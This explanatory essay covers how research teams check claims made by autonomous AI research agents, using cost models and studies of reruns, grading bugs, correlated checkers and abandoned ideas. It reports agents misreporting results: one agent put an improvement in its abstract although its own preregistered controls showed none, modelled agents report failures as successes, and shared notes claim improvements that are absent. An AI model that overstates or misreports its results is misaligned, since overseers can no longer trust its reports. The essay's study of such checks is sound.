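A rerun can reproduce every number in a report whose conclusion is wrong. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a reviewer reran five papers by autonomous agents and reproduced the reported numbers each time, but still asked for major revisions to four of them. In one, the agent tested whether adding embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) improved a model. The planned control runs, with shuffled embeddings or other random seeds, produced changes just as large. The agent still presented the improvement in the abstract, which broke a rule it had written before seeing the results.

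The conclusion of a failure report can also be wrong even when its numbers are correct. Maier writes that audits by agents reproduced every headline number they tested, yet 68 percent of 552 abstracts with null results presented a non-significant result as proof of no effect.

Hullman (2026) argues in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that reproducibility is necessary but not sufficient for a valid result, and objects to using checks like this as automatic filters. The value calculation supports that objection.

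### When the check itself is wrong

*Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, from AI Snake Oil, reports that over a third of the papers in the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge could not be reproduced, even by experts with the code and data. Agents working alone may fail more often, since Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found that AI without human help reproduced 37 percent of results. As with the ICML reruns, a failed attempt to reproduce a result does not by itself mean that the result is false.

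Scoring programs also have bugs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes a set of tests for coding agents in which the developers found 28 defects. Of these, 24 caused tests to reject correct work and 2 caused them to accept incorrect work. The developers had at first blamed the model in all but one case. Some thresholds were so strict that nobody could reach them by following the instructions.

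*Veritas* (2026), by contrast, audited the official scoring of several benchmarks and found that most of the defects made it too lenient. On a coding benchmark called DeepSWE, the scoring for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. On another benchmark, a model acting as judge changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks.

A team can test the check on cases with known answers, such as a method that has worked for years and a change that does nothing, like a new random seed presented as an improvement. If the check rejects the first or passes the second, it is unreliable, and the team can't yet use its verdict to judge method A. Submitting the same report several times will also show how often the verdict changes between runs.

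Some checkers avoid errors by not giving a definite verdict. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, presented at ICML 2026, tested pipelines in which models propose a claim, criticise it and try to refute it. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o often returned "Uncertain", which in many conditions left the false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false, undefined. GPT-5.4 labelled nearly all claims valid, with a false discovery rate of 75 percent, so a pass from a checker like this is very little evidence that a claim is true.

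The false discovery rate rose for every model tested when the model repeatedly refined its own claims, so a longer discussion among the agents is a poor substitute for an outside check.

An "Uncertain" verdict gives the team no new information about whether a report is true. Suppose the 80 percent check gives a clear verdict on only 40 percent of reports, whether they are true or false. For method A, the check is then worth 40 percent as much, about $4,700. How the team treats the other 60 percent can matter more. If reports had a 50 percent chance of being false, building unchecked would be worth $18,250. Treating every "Uncertain" as a rejection would reduce that to about $9,900, while following the clear verdicts and building on every "Uncertain" report would raise it to about $20,800.

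### Two checkers that miss the same errors

Adding a second checker can catch more false results, but it can also reject more true ones. Suppose two checkers each catch 80 percent of false results and reject 10 percent of true ones, and the team builds on a result only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96 percent of false results and reject 19 percent of true ones.

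The benefit depends on how many errors both checkers miss. In the middle row below, half of each checker's misses, or 10 percent of all false results, are errors that neither can find. Each checker has an eight in nine chance of catching any other error, so both miss about another 1 percent of all false results by chance, and together they catch 89 percent. The checkers' false alarms are independent in every row.

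| Overlap in what the checkers miss | False results caught | Worth of both checkers |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond chance | 96% | $12,900 |
| Half | 89% | $11,700 |
| Complete | 80% | $10,200 |

One checker alone is worth $11,700. If the two checkers share half of their misses, the second adds no value, because its extra false alarms cost as much as its extra catches save. If they share all of their misses, the team does better to ignore the second checker. Two approvals would look like strong confirmation in either case.

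A second check is useful only if the first checker has approved the report. For method A, an independent second check is then worth about $3,000, far less than the first, because the first approval has already lowered the chance that the report is false from 72 to 36 percent.

Maier reports that many of the 936 agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same model families. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes using a second model to check economics research, warns that an error shared by the model that proposes a proof and the model that checks it would go unnoticed. So would a numerical check that confirms a claim only on the random seed it used.

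For this reason, Zhou normally uses a reviewer from a different company than the model that writes the code. The precaution is sensible, though the study's one same-company comparison shows no obvious leniency. When another GPT model wrote the code, the GPT reviewer rejected 2.8 submissions per trial, at least as many as for any other coder. But there were only five such trials, and counting rejections can't reveal errors that both models missed.

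Indirect evidence also suggests that different models miss different errors. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that groups of mostly open-weight models were very cost-effective at finding errors. A group can find more errors than its best member only if the others catch some that member missed.

Adding a human checker does not guarantee an independent check either. Brodeur and colleagues found that AI assistance gave human checkers no measurable advantage, and that checkers who used it found fewer major errors. One possible reason is that people look less carefully where the AI has already looked. The team could ask the person to finish the audit before reading the AI's verdict.

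To measure how often two checkers miss the same errors, the team can plant 50 errors in old reports and give both checkers the same reports. If each checker misses 10, the number missed by both should be about 2 if their misses are independent, between 5 and 6 if half have a shared cause, and 10 if all do.

### Which check to run first

Most of the cost of checking a result is paying for people's time. A blog post, *editorial screening when science is cheap*, describes an automated reproduction of a study's main results that took 14 minutes, compared with a cautious estimate of 40 hours for a person. When Zhou used the cheapest coding model, writing and approving a tool cost a median of $6.50, of which $0.68 went to the coding model and the rest to the models that directed and reviewed it.

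Human review is much slower than the agents' work. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes agents that produced notes, drafts and proofs in five fields within weeks, and estimates that a full review would take the researchers months. A team that gets many reports therefore has to reserve human review for those where it could change a decision.

In the earlier estimate, 216 of every 300 reported successes were false. Of those, 171 were failures the agent reported as successes, and 45 were lucky runs. Rerunning the same code can expose only the lucky runs.

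The prices below are invented, except that a rerun costs as much as the original test. In the audit, someone paid $100 an hour spends half a day recomputing the result from the code and logs, and finds nine in ten of the misreported failures. The larger rerun uses four times as many runs as the original test, so it is very unlikely to reject a method that works. The rates for the automatic checks come from Zhou.

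| Check | Price | False results caught | True results rejected | Worth by itself | Percentage points caught per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic checks | $5 | 28% | 0% | $4,600 | 550 |
| Audit of code and logs | $400 | 71% | 5% | $11,100 | 18 |
| Rerun, same size | $500 | 20% | 19% | almost $0 | 4 |
| Rerun, four times the size | $2,000 | 20% | almost 0% | $3,200 | 1 |

The last column gives the order in which to run the checks after the team excludes those that reject too many working methods. Without that exclusion, the four-cent text-only referee would come first, and the same-size rerun would come before the larger rerun. The same-size rerun is nearly worthless because it rejects true and false results about equally often.

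The automatic checks come first because each report they stop saves the price of an audit. The audit comes next, and the team pays for the large rerun only if the audit finds nothing wrong. If we leave the automatic checks out of the arithmetic, this order costs about $1,350 per report on average. Doing the large rerun before the audit would catch the same false positives but cost about $2,340.

The audit also makes the rerun more valuable. A report that passes the audit still has a 44 percent chance of being false, but most of the remaining false results are lucky runs, and a rerun is a good way to find those. For such a report, the $2,000 rerun is worth about $7,100. A rerun or an audit on fresh test items, such as the 64 that Hu and Tang set aside, would also show how much of the gain is real.

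If method A passes both checks, the chance that the report is false falls to about 20 percent. The original check, with its 10 percent false alarm rate, can change the decision only if that chance is at least 24 percent, so the team should start building rather than run another check of that quality.

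## Weighing false leads against missed discoveries

The checks recommended so far reject few methods that work. Stricter checks would stop more false results but also cause more missed discoveries, meaning true effects that the team rejects or drops. Researchers disagree about which mistake is worse.

In the example, wrongly rejecting method A costs the team $60,000, while believing a false report costs $23,500, so one missed discovery costs as much as about 2.6 false leads. But false reports are also about 2.6 times as common as true ones (72 percent against 28), so believing every report and rejecting every report have almost the same expected cost. Whether the team should lean towards trust or suspicion therefore depends on whether $23,500 is an accurate estimate of the cost of a false lead.

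### The case for tolerating false leads

People and organisations often seem to dislike risk and resist change. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) offers another explanation for this behaviour, which it calls the hot stove effect. The name refers to Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. The same mechanism kept method B out of favour in the earlier example, where it was not tested again after an unlucky first result.

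Suppose a team tests many methods that are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each test has an error of 3 points. It runs nine more tests on every method that looks better than the baseline and drops the rest. The dropped half looked 2.4 points worse than the baseline on average, and the team never corrects that estimate because it doesn't test those methods again. For the other half, the average apparent gain shrinks to about 0.2 points over the ten tests. Across all the methods, the team's average estimate is 1.1 points below the baseline, even though each test was unbiased.

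Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument to learners that test a disappointing option less often instead of dropping it. If the team gave each disappointing method one more test, its average estimate would rise to −0.5 points, still too low. Research agents behaved somewhat like Denrell's learners on the training-speed task, where they seldom built on results they had interpreted as showing no improvement.

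Checking every result also uses up experiments that could have tested new ideas. In *Solving the replication crisis by replicating less*, the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky describes a scientific community that he and Klaus Oberauer simulated. Each simulation began with 100 experiments, and 9 percent of the possible effects were real. With 80 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate, about 12 experiments produced positive results, of which 7 were true and 5 were false.

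Lewandowsky and Oberauer compared two policies. Under one, researchers repeated every successful experiment before publishing it. Under the other, they published at once, and the community repeated only the findings that attracted interest, roughly the most-cited tenth. Both policies found about the same number of true effects that interested the community, but repeating everything first took about ten more experiments, or a tenth of the total effort. When a good theory guided the search, the extra effort rose to nearly 40 percent because more experiments succeeded and needed repeating.

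This result follows from the assumption that a community is much more interested in some findings than in others, so replicating a finding that everyone will ignore wastes effort.

*Robust Science with Low Replicability?* (2020) objects that social psychology could hardly be a robust science if only a quarter of its published findings can be replicated. The simulation weakens this objection because almost every effect that passed two tests was real, but that result depends on a low false positive rate. If the rate were 20 percent in both tests, about 39 percent of the effects that passed twice would be false.

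The simulation also counts only experiments, so it leaves out the work that people build on a false result before anyone repeats the test. Lewandowsky and Oberauer recognise this danger and propose publishing unrepeated findings provisionally, for example with a one-year ban on citing them. Their model therefore supports postponing the check until somebody wants to use the result, and the team with method A has reached that point.

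Fiedler, Kutzner and Krueger (2012), in *The long way from α-error control to validity proper*, argue that missed discoveries are often a more serious problem than false positives in behavioural science. They draw on a 1960 experiment in which Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule. To find the rule, people proposed other sets of three numbers and learned whether each one fitted. Many guessed that the numbers had to rise by two and tried sets such as 8, 10, 12. These sets always fitted, because the actual rule was only that the numbers had to rise.

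A stricter statistical test would not have helped these people, because every set they tried did fit the rule. They needed to try a set that their guess ruled out, such as 1, 2, 9. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that science gains more from testing rival explanations than from tightening the standard for publication. For method A, a rival explanation might be that longer training would have produced the same gain with any method. Their argument therefore supports changing the kind of check more than loosening it.

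Researchers also tend to read too much into a non-significant result. *Too Good to be False* (Hartgerink and colleagues) cites a finding that about 60 percent of researchers take such a result to mean that there is no effect. A team that makes this mistake has no reason to test the idea again.

Together, these arguments can make a strong case for building on a result before checking whether it is true. If follow-up work always exposed a false result by the end of the first week, at a cost of $3,500, building without any check would be worth about $14,300 on average. The milder check from the previous section, which catches 80 percent of false results and rejects 10 percent of true ones, would add only about $340, less than the $400 price of an audit.

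### The case against waiting for errors to surface

*Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery* (McElreath and Smaldino, 2018) models how repeated testing separates true hypotheses from false ones. In each round, researchers either test a new hypothesis or retest a published one. Each hypothesis has a tally, which is its number of published successes minus published failures. The tally tends to rise for true hypotheses and fall for false ones.

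The tally a hypothesis needs to be probably true depends mainly on the prior and the false positive rate. With a prior of 10 percent, power of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent, most hypotheses with a tally of two are true. McElreath and Smaldino also tried a prior of 1 in 1,000, power of 60 percent, a false positive rate of 10 percent and many unpublished failures. In that case, a hypothesis needed a tally of five or more.

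The earlier odds calculation gives similar numbers for research agents. Each reported success multiplies the odds that a method works by 16 if agents never misreport failures, and by 3.5 if they report 20 percent of failures as successes. The table shows how many reported successes in a row it takes before a method is more likely than not to work.

| Prior | Successes needed, no misreporting | Successes needed, 20 percent of failures misreported |
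|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 6 |

These numbers are based on the assumption that each test's errors are independent. McElreath and Smaldino make the same assumption, but point out that whatever makes a first result unreliable makes the repeats unreliable too. A team exploring long shots should therefore not expect one or two follow-up experiments to settle whether a method works.

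Their model also gives some support to the concern about missed discoveries. With a 10 percent prior and the more favourable settings, a hypothesis with one success and one failure still has a 27 percent chance of being true, nearly three times the prior, so dropping it after the failure could be a mistake. But in the model, leaving the failures of brand-new hypotheses unpublished does little harm, since most new hypotheses are false and one more failure adds little information.

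A false idea can also survive indefinitely if the people judging it already believe it. The economist Milton Friedman argued that when experimental evidence is lacking, false theories are discarded more slowly but are still discarded. Akerlof and Michaillat (2018), in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, tested this argument with a model of two competing schools of thought, one closer to the truth. In the model, established scientists train students in their own school, and a randomly chosen established scientist then decides whether each student gets a permanent post.

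If the evaluators are unbiased, the better school always wins in the end, as Friedman expected. A modest preference for one's own school can change this. Let α be the share of the better school's candidates that unbiased evaluators would reject, and let ε be the strength of the bias. *Power* here means the share of the worse school's candidates that unbiased evaluators would reject. The better school is certain to win only if

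power ≥ α + ε ÷ (1 + ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2, and unbiased evaluators would reject 50 percent of the better school's candidates and 55 percent of the worse school's. Evaluators from the better school then reject their own school's candidates, and accept the worse school's, a fifth less often than unbiased evaluators would. Evaluators from the worse school shift both rates the other way.

The threshold is 0.5 + 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 67 percent, and the power is only 55 percent, so the outcome depends on the starting point. The better school needs to start with at least 37 percent of established scientists to win. If it starts with 30 percent, its candidates succeed 46 percent of the time and the worse school's candidates 49 percent, so the better school shrinks. Akerlof and Michaillat's historical examples of inferior ideas that persisted include bloodletting in the nineteenth century and radical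 mastectomy in the twentieth.

The model leaves out some ways to abandon a false idea. Its scientists never change their minds, but a team with a ten-week project can drop an idea without waiting for anyone to retire. The team could still create a similar bias by having an AI judge choose proposals by how well they fit method A. If the team's tests were also weak, more rounds of proposals might only strengthen its commitment to A.

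### Whether follow-up work tests the claim

The two sides assume different things about what happens after a success. In Denrell and March's argument, each further use of an option provides new evidence about it. In Lewandowsky and Oberauer's simulation, researchers repeat the original test whenever a finding is interesting enough. But in the historical cases from biomedicine and psychology, much of the follow-up work assumed the original claim was true, so it could go on for years without exposing the error.

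A team that leaves method A switched on in every run while it adjusts something else is only assuming that A works. To test that claim, it has to compare runs with and without A. Suppose the team does five follow-up experiments a week, and each such comparison has a one in five chance of exposing a false result. The weekly chance of finding the error is about 18 percent if one experiment in five includes the comparison, and about 5 percent if only one in twenty does.

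In the cost model, that difference roughly doubles the cost of a false lead, from about $25,000 to $50,700. The team therefore has some control over which side of the dispute is right for its own work. If it includes a run without A in more of its experiments, it can lower the cost of a false lead and trust positive results more readily. But the comparison must be able to expose whatever error may be present. A hundred runs with and without A will all agree if they share the same broken scoring code.

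### Directions dropped in two agent projects

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on how agents abandon ideas. In the study, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. People who had spent months on the same questions graded the results.

One question was whether changes to a language model's parameters can measure and control its personality traits. The other was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. Each agent had $3,000 for model use, hardware credits, six days, and full access to a computer and the web. The researchers first allowed five days and added the sixth after the agents submitted drafts that their own reviewers had rejected.

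| | Personality traits | Accuracy detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, out of 6 | 2 (reject) | 1 (strong reject) |
| Quality, out of 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity, out of 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Significance, out of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Originality, out of 4 | 3 | 2 |

Both reviewers said the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, so the low scores did not come from a shortage of ideas. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, rejected them after small tests on hand-made or artificial data, and so ended up with their weakest ones.

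The agent working on personality traits had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. When a quick test of the first gave some positive results, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. It later dropped the most interesting line of work, its intended main claim that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, because a weak early test found no effect. One reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent failed to produce such effects largely because its datasets were small.

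The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that signals from inside the model could not provide a better detector. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called the step from a few failed signals to a general impossibility "a huge leap", but he also wrote that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried do not work. The agent may therefore have been right to drop each of those signals but wrong to conclude that no internal signal could provide a better detector.

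A group of approaches can still include one that works even after every test fails, especially if the tests have low power. Suppose six approaches each have an independent 10 percent chance of working, and each gets one test with 40 percent power and a 5 percent false positive rate. The chance that at least one works is 47 percent before testing and still 33 percent if all six tests fail. With 80 percent power, it would fall to 13 percent.

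Neither agent ever started over. Both kept asking AI reviewers for comments and responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but none of the 15 rounds of self-review ended in acceptance. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". The agents could have started a fresh copy of the model with no record of the failed attempts, but they rarely did.

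The researchers repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software, partly to see whether their own setup had caused the problems. This agent improved on the earlier work by finding a real dataset with the kind of change the detector was meant to notice. But it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left for a larger test of the one it chose. Its experiments were again too small, and its paper made no new contribution.

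The study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not instead report that they had made no progress, which may have led them to write up negative results. The core researchers acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In AI as Normal Technology, they add that they would like future studies to include people who disagree with them.

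The study shows that agents can abandon ideas on weak evidence and fail to return to them. Nobody properly tested the abandoned ideas afterward, so the number that would have worked is unknown. This is the largest gap in the evidence for weighing false leads against missed discoveries.

### When a stricter check pays

Suppose the team can replace the milder check with a stricter one that catches 95 percent of false results but rejects 30 percent of true ones. Of 100 reports like the one on method A, 72 are false and 28 are true.

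| | Milder check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| False results that the team builds on | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| Working methods that the team rejects | 2.8 | 8.4 |

Compared with the milder check, the stricter one prevents 10.8 more false leads, which saves about $254,000, but causes 5.6 more missed discoveries, which cost $336,000. Before subtracting the cost of running each check, the stricter one is worth about $10,900 per report and the milder one $11,700, so the team would do better with the milder check even if both were free.

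More generally, a stricter check is worth more than a milder one if

P(false) × extra share of false results caught × loss > P(true) × extra share of true results rejected × gain

For these two checks, the extra shares are 15 and 20 percentage points. With the other inputs unchanged, the stricter check becomes the better choice if any one of these is true:

- A false lead costs more than about $31,100.
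- A working method is worth less than about $45,300.
- The chance that the report is false is above about 77 percent.

In the cost model, a false lead costs more than $31,100 if the weekly chance of finding the error is below about 14 percent. With five follow-up experiments a week, as in the earlier example, the chance is that low if fewer than about 15 percent of them include a run without method A. The next table shows each policy's value per report, before subtracting the cost of the check.

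| Weekly chance of finding the error | Cost of a false lead | Build without a check | Milder check | Stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $3,500 | $14,300 | $14,600 | $11,600 |
| 40% | $10,600 | $9,200 | $13,600 | $11,400 |
| 20% | $23,500 | −$100 | $11,700 | $10,900 |
| 5% | $50,700 | −$19,700 | $7,800 | $9,900 |

In the top row, a team would do better to start building immediately than to pay $400 for either check. In the bottom row, follow-up work rarely exposes an error, and the stricter check is worth about $2,100 more than the milder one. A claim about training speed may belong near the top of the table, and a claim about honesty probably belongs near the bottom.

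If method A fails the stricter check, the chance that it works falls from 28 to about 11 percent, close to the 10 percent it had before the agent ran any experiment. Method A is then about as promising as an untested idea, so it belongs back on the list with B to E.

Checking rejected reports a second time can be worthwhile if there is still time to use the method. Suppose the team runs the milder check on every report that the stricter check rejects, and the two checks make independent errors. The second check is then worth about $1,700 per rejected report. Using both checks is worth about $12,200 per original report, more than using either alone, although the team has to run the second check on 77 percent of the reports. The second check is worth less if both checks tend to reject the same working methods.

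The agent that rejected six detectors in 14 hours could have afforded something similar. It left 59 percent of its $3,000 budget unspent, enough to spend about $295 re-examining each detector.

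## Building on a result in stages and undoing it when it fails

Even if method A passes an audit and a larger rerun, the report still has about a one in five chance of being false. The team can limit the harm from a false report by testing the claim again in its first follow-up experiment, releasing money in stages, and keeping some work going on methods B to E.

### A first experiment that could expose the error

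Suppose the team starts by trying ten learning rates for method A. If A is switched on in every run, one of the ten will score highest whether A works or not. Running each learning rate both with and without A takes twice as many runs but also tests whether A helps.

Before the first run, the team should write down what it expects to see if A works and what it expects if A does nothing. If the two predictions are the same, the experiment cannot show whether A works, and the team should run a different one first.

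The comparison also needs enough runs. If each run has an error of 3 points and A really adds 2 points, the team needs about 20 runs with A and 20 without to catch 80 percent of useless methods while rejecting only 10 percent of working ones. At $50 a run, those 40 runs cost $2,000. If A adds only 1 point and the team still rejects 10 percent of working methods, it would catch only 41 percent of useless ones with 40 runs, and would need about 160 runs to catch 80 percent.

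More runs don't help if both arms share a fault. In Research City, the lab that retested the claim about growing models rebuilt the whole training pipeline and reran both arms. Asaria and colleagues report that the lab's baseline differed greatly from the one in the earlier paper because the lab had assembled its training data anew. The lab therefore compared the grown model only with its own baseline. Using the old baseline would have mixed the effect of growth with the effect of different data.

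Research City also grants computing credit for proposals to test a claim, whether or not the claim survives, so a lab loses no credit by refuting the claim. A team can do the same by approving the budget for the first comparison before anyone knows the result.

### Releasing the money in stages

In a staged plan, the first week's $2,000 in the cost model pays for the comparison with and without A, and spending grows only if A passes.

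The table shows what the team loses on average if A does not work, including the lost surplus from the other methods. The first column gives d, the chance of finding the error in the first week alone.

| Chance of finding the error in the first week | Loss if d is 20% in later weeks | Loss if d is 5% in later weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $23,500 | $43,300 |
| 40% | $18,500 | $33,300 |
| 60% | $13,500 | $23,400 |
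| 80% | $8,500 | $13,400 |

A good first test saves about twice as much when later work is unlikely to expose the error. The expected loss is about the same with a 60 percent chance of exposing the error in the first week and 5 percent in each of the next nine as with a 20 percent chance in each of the ten weeks. If the team postpones a test with an 80 percent chance of exposing the error from the first week to the fifth, and the chance is 20 percent in every other week, the expected loss rises from $8,500 to $16,600.

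Whether the team should stop after one failed comparison depends on how much it has already checked the report. For an unchecked report, which has a 72 percent chance of being false, stopping after one failure saves about $10,800 on average and costs about $1,800 because false alarms lead the team to abandon working methods. For a report that has passed both checks, stopping after one failure saves only $3,000 and costs about $5,100. In that case, the team does better to hold spending at $2,000, repeat the comparison, and stop only if A fails again. If the two comparisons have independent errors, a working method fails both only 1 percent of the time, and this rule leaves the team about $900 better off than having no such test.

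Each stage needs a new measurement, because the score that led to the last round of funding may have been due to luck. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that revises its own search procedure while it works on a task. In one run, it remeasured a program with a recorded speed-up of 3.29 and got 3.02, 3.02, 3.22 and 3.15. In another, where lower costs were better, it remeasured a program with a recorded cost of 1.16 million and got 1.64 to 1.71 million.

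A remeasurement can also reuse old results. In a third run, Organon's procedure for averaging repeated scores counted stored results as new samples, so the estimate appeared to rest on more evidence than it did. The agent found the mistake and began to require fresh measurements. A team can guard against this by checking that the runs used to measure each stage have different dates and seeds, and by keeping the scoring outside the agent's control.

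### Keeping a share for the alternatives

Like the UCB algorithm, Thompson sampling keeps testing methods that have fallen behind. It chooses each method with a probability equal to the chance that the method is the best.

Suppose method A has passed three of four small tests and method B has failed its only test. Thompson sampling starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely for each method, then updates those probabilities after each test. To choose which method to test next, a computer draws one rate for each method at random according to those probabilities and picks the method with the higher draw.

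With these records, B wins the draw one time in seven. If nobody had tested B, it would win one time in three, since an untested method could still be very good. B's chance would also rise to one in three, even with its one failure, if A failed its next three tests. The team never has to decide to return to B, because B's share grows as the evidence for A weakens.

The method depends on accurate counts. If a scoring bug gave A ten more passes, B's share would fall from one in seven to about one in 45. Reserving a fixed minimum for B to E, such as a fifth of the budget, protects against this. The direct saving is small. If A is false and d is 20 percent, spending a fifth of the time on B reduces the lost surplus from $6,700 to about $5,400. The larger benefit is that the team has recent evidence about B when it needs to replace A.

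*Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee et al., 2026) added Thompson sampling to AIDE, an agent that searches through versions of a program. Over ten runs on each of nine data-science competitions, the number of runs that produced no usable result fell from 33 to 15 out of 90, with everything else the same. In a second agent, MLEvolve, Thompson sampling gave a better average score in five competitions, a worse one in three and a tie in one, though most of the differences were within the noise.

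These results mainly show that Thompson sampling helps an agent move on from programs that visibly fail. A program that crashed earned a reward of zero, so the agent soon tried something else. A false success would earn a high reward and attract more attempts. Au and colleagues also found that language models often write nearly the same program repeatedly, and when they do, a better way of choosing among the programs helps little.

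Organon ran into that problem on a programming-contest task called AHC008, where it had 100 attempts. Six of eight attempts went to a group of eight nearly identical programs with scores around 5.2 million. One attempt outside that group then produced the largest gain of the run. In response, the agent used 75 percent of its selections to develop strong programs and 25 percent to explore branches with topics it had not yet tried.

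At first, the exploration mode did not work as intended. The agents writing the programs labelled their topics in a format that the selection code could not read, so it chose among empty labels. Organon noticed the problem when it checked its selection log and found no topics. A team could make the same mistake by setting aside a fifth of its budget for alternatives and never checking whether the money went to different ideas.

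The best score in this run rose from 3.67 to 8.88 million, but Ahmed and colleagues analysed only one run per task and changed many things along the way, so they cannot say how much the split contributed. Spreading effort was not always right. On the LayerNorm task, Organon gave extra weight to unusual programs, then found that only the leading line was still improving, so it removed the extra weight and gave the leading line two and a half times the normal weight.

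### Whether agents should see one another's results

If everybody sees every result at once, an unlucky early test can make the whole group drop a good method. *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (Kevin Zollman, 2007) illustrates this with four medical researchers choosing between an established treatment and a new one. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 percent, so only the last two try it.

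The new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it, which happens 16 percent of the time. After all four researchers have seen both results, even the most optimistic puts the chance that the new treatment is better at 46 percent. So nobody tries it again, and more work on the old treatment cannot reveal the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56 percent and run another trial.

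Zollman then simulated larger groups. When researchers sat in a ring and saw only their two neighbours' results, the group found the better treatment more often than when everyone saw all the results, but it took much longer.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings and found that his result holds only when the problem is hard. Zollman had given the two treatments success rates of 50 and 50.1 percent. With ten researchers and 1,000 trials each per round, the ring's advantage fell below 2 percentage points when the better treatment succeeded 51 percent of the time, and disappeared at 52.5 percent.

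The advantage also shrank in larger groups, while the delay grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the fully connected group reached the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. The ring was right every time but took 1,977 rounds.

Limiting communication therefore helps when there are few researchers, small samples and options that are hard to tell apart. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, agrees that variety matters mainly for difficult problems and that preserving it delays agreement. *Free Information Disrupts Even Bayesian Crowds* (Stein, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the original concern. In its simulation, unlimited exchange could make a group's beliefs less accurate even when its members cooperated and processed information perfectly. However, *How should we promote transient diversity in science?*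 (2023) warns that keeping views diverse can do harm if it stops a community from agreeing quickly on a theory that works.

The team with method A has a hard problem in this sense, because its tests are small and its five methods differ by no more than the measurement error. But it has only ten weeks. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone accepts or rejects a theory, which avoids the drawbacks of hiding results. The team could share every score but give each method at least 20 runs before dropping it.

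That rule would mostly protect good methods from being dropped. In Zollman's model, a group that wrongly favours the new treatment always finds out eventually, because every use of the treatment also tests it. Follow-up work that assumes A works doesn't test A, so the team still needs to compare results with and without it.

### Undoing a false lead

Suppose that at the end of the fourth week, a comparison shows that A adds nothing. The team now has to do four things:

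1. List everything that depended on the result.
2. Rerun or withdraw each item on the list.
3. Correct the notes and shared memory that agents read.
4. Reconsider the alternatives it dropped because of A.

The cause of the error determines which results belong on the list. If A's gain was luck, a comparison of two learning rates with A switched on in both arms may still be sound, because A made no difference to either. The false claim itself doesn't affect a comparison between a run with A and the old baseline, but the team should stop crediting A for any gain. If the cause was a bug in the scoring code, every score from that code is suspect, including scores for B to E.

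The team's notes are an unreliable record of which work used A. In one of Organon's runs, the shared notes listed improvements for the leading programs that some of those programs lacked. An agent discovered this only when it couldn't find one of the improvements in the program it had been given. Searching the code and settings of each run takes longer than reading the notes, but it also finds copies of A that nobody recorded.

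Rerunning every result that depends on A can cost too much. If there are 12 and each rerun costs $500, the total is $6,000. If the team plans to use only four of them, it can rerun those for $2,000 and mark the other eight as withdrawn. The reruns can introduce a new error if the team switches A off but keeps settings it tuned with A on, because the new baseline may then be badly tuned, as AdamW was in several of the optimiser papers.

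Removing a method also leaves in place whatever people or agents built with it. Organon records what each change added to its search procedure so that it can reverse the change. It withdrew at least one earlier change in 12 of its 21 runs. On one task, it restored an older version of a component but kept the programs it had found with the newer one. That saved useful work, but after a false lead the same approach could keep work that depends on the error. The team should also save a copy before each repair. Organon once had to restore a program because an attempted fix would have reduced the program's average score to zero.

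Correcting the shared memory matters because agents can quickly spread what they read there. When Au and colleagues gave AIDE a shared list of known bugs and fixes, the proportion of programs that hit a bug the agent had already seen fell from 46 to 7.8 percent. A false entry in such a list could presumably spread just as fast.

A correction needs to explain what went wrong. Au and colleagues also tested an agent called ML-Master, whose memory recorded that a program had crashed but not why, so the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach. An entry that reads only "method A failed" could have a similar effect. If the entry instead reads "the gain disappeared on fresh test items", the next agent can see which test a new version of A has to pass.

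The correction also has to reach the agents. One version of Organon's memory stored only the first line of each report, which was always the same introduction, so later agents learned nothing from it. In human science, many papers still cite a retracted study without mentioning the retraction. Zollman describes a model that helps explain this, in which only people who already believed the false claim take up the correction and pass it on. The team should therefore replace the original entry instead of adding a correction elsewhere, then start a new agent and check what it receives.

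Even an agent that receives a correction may ignore it. Au and colleagues put a deliberately misleading data analysis into AIDE's instructions to see whether the agent would use it. The agent acknowledged the analysis in only 21 percent of cases and let it affect the choice of input variables in 5 percent. Ignoring the analysis was better in this experiment because it was misleading, but an agent could ignore a true correction just as easily. It is safer to remove A from the default settings and have the launch script reject any run that switches it on without permission.

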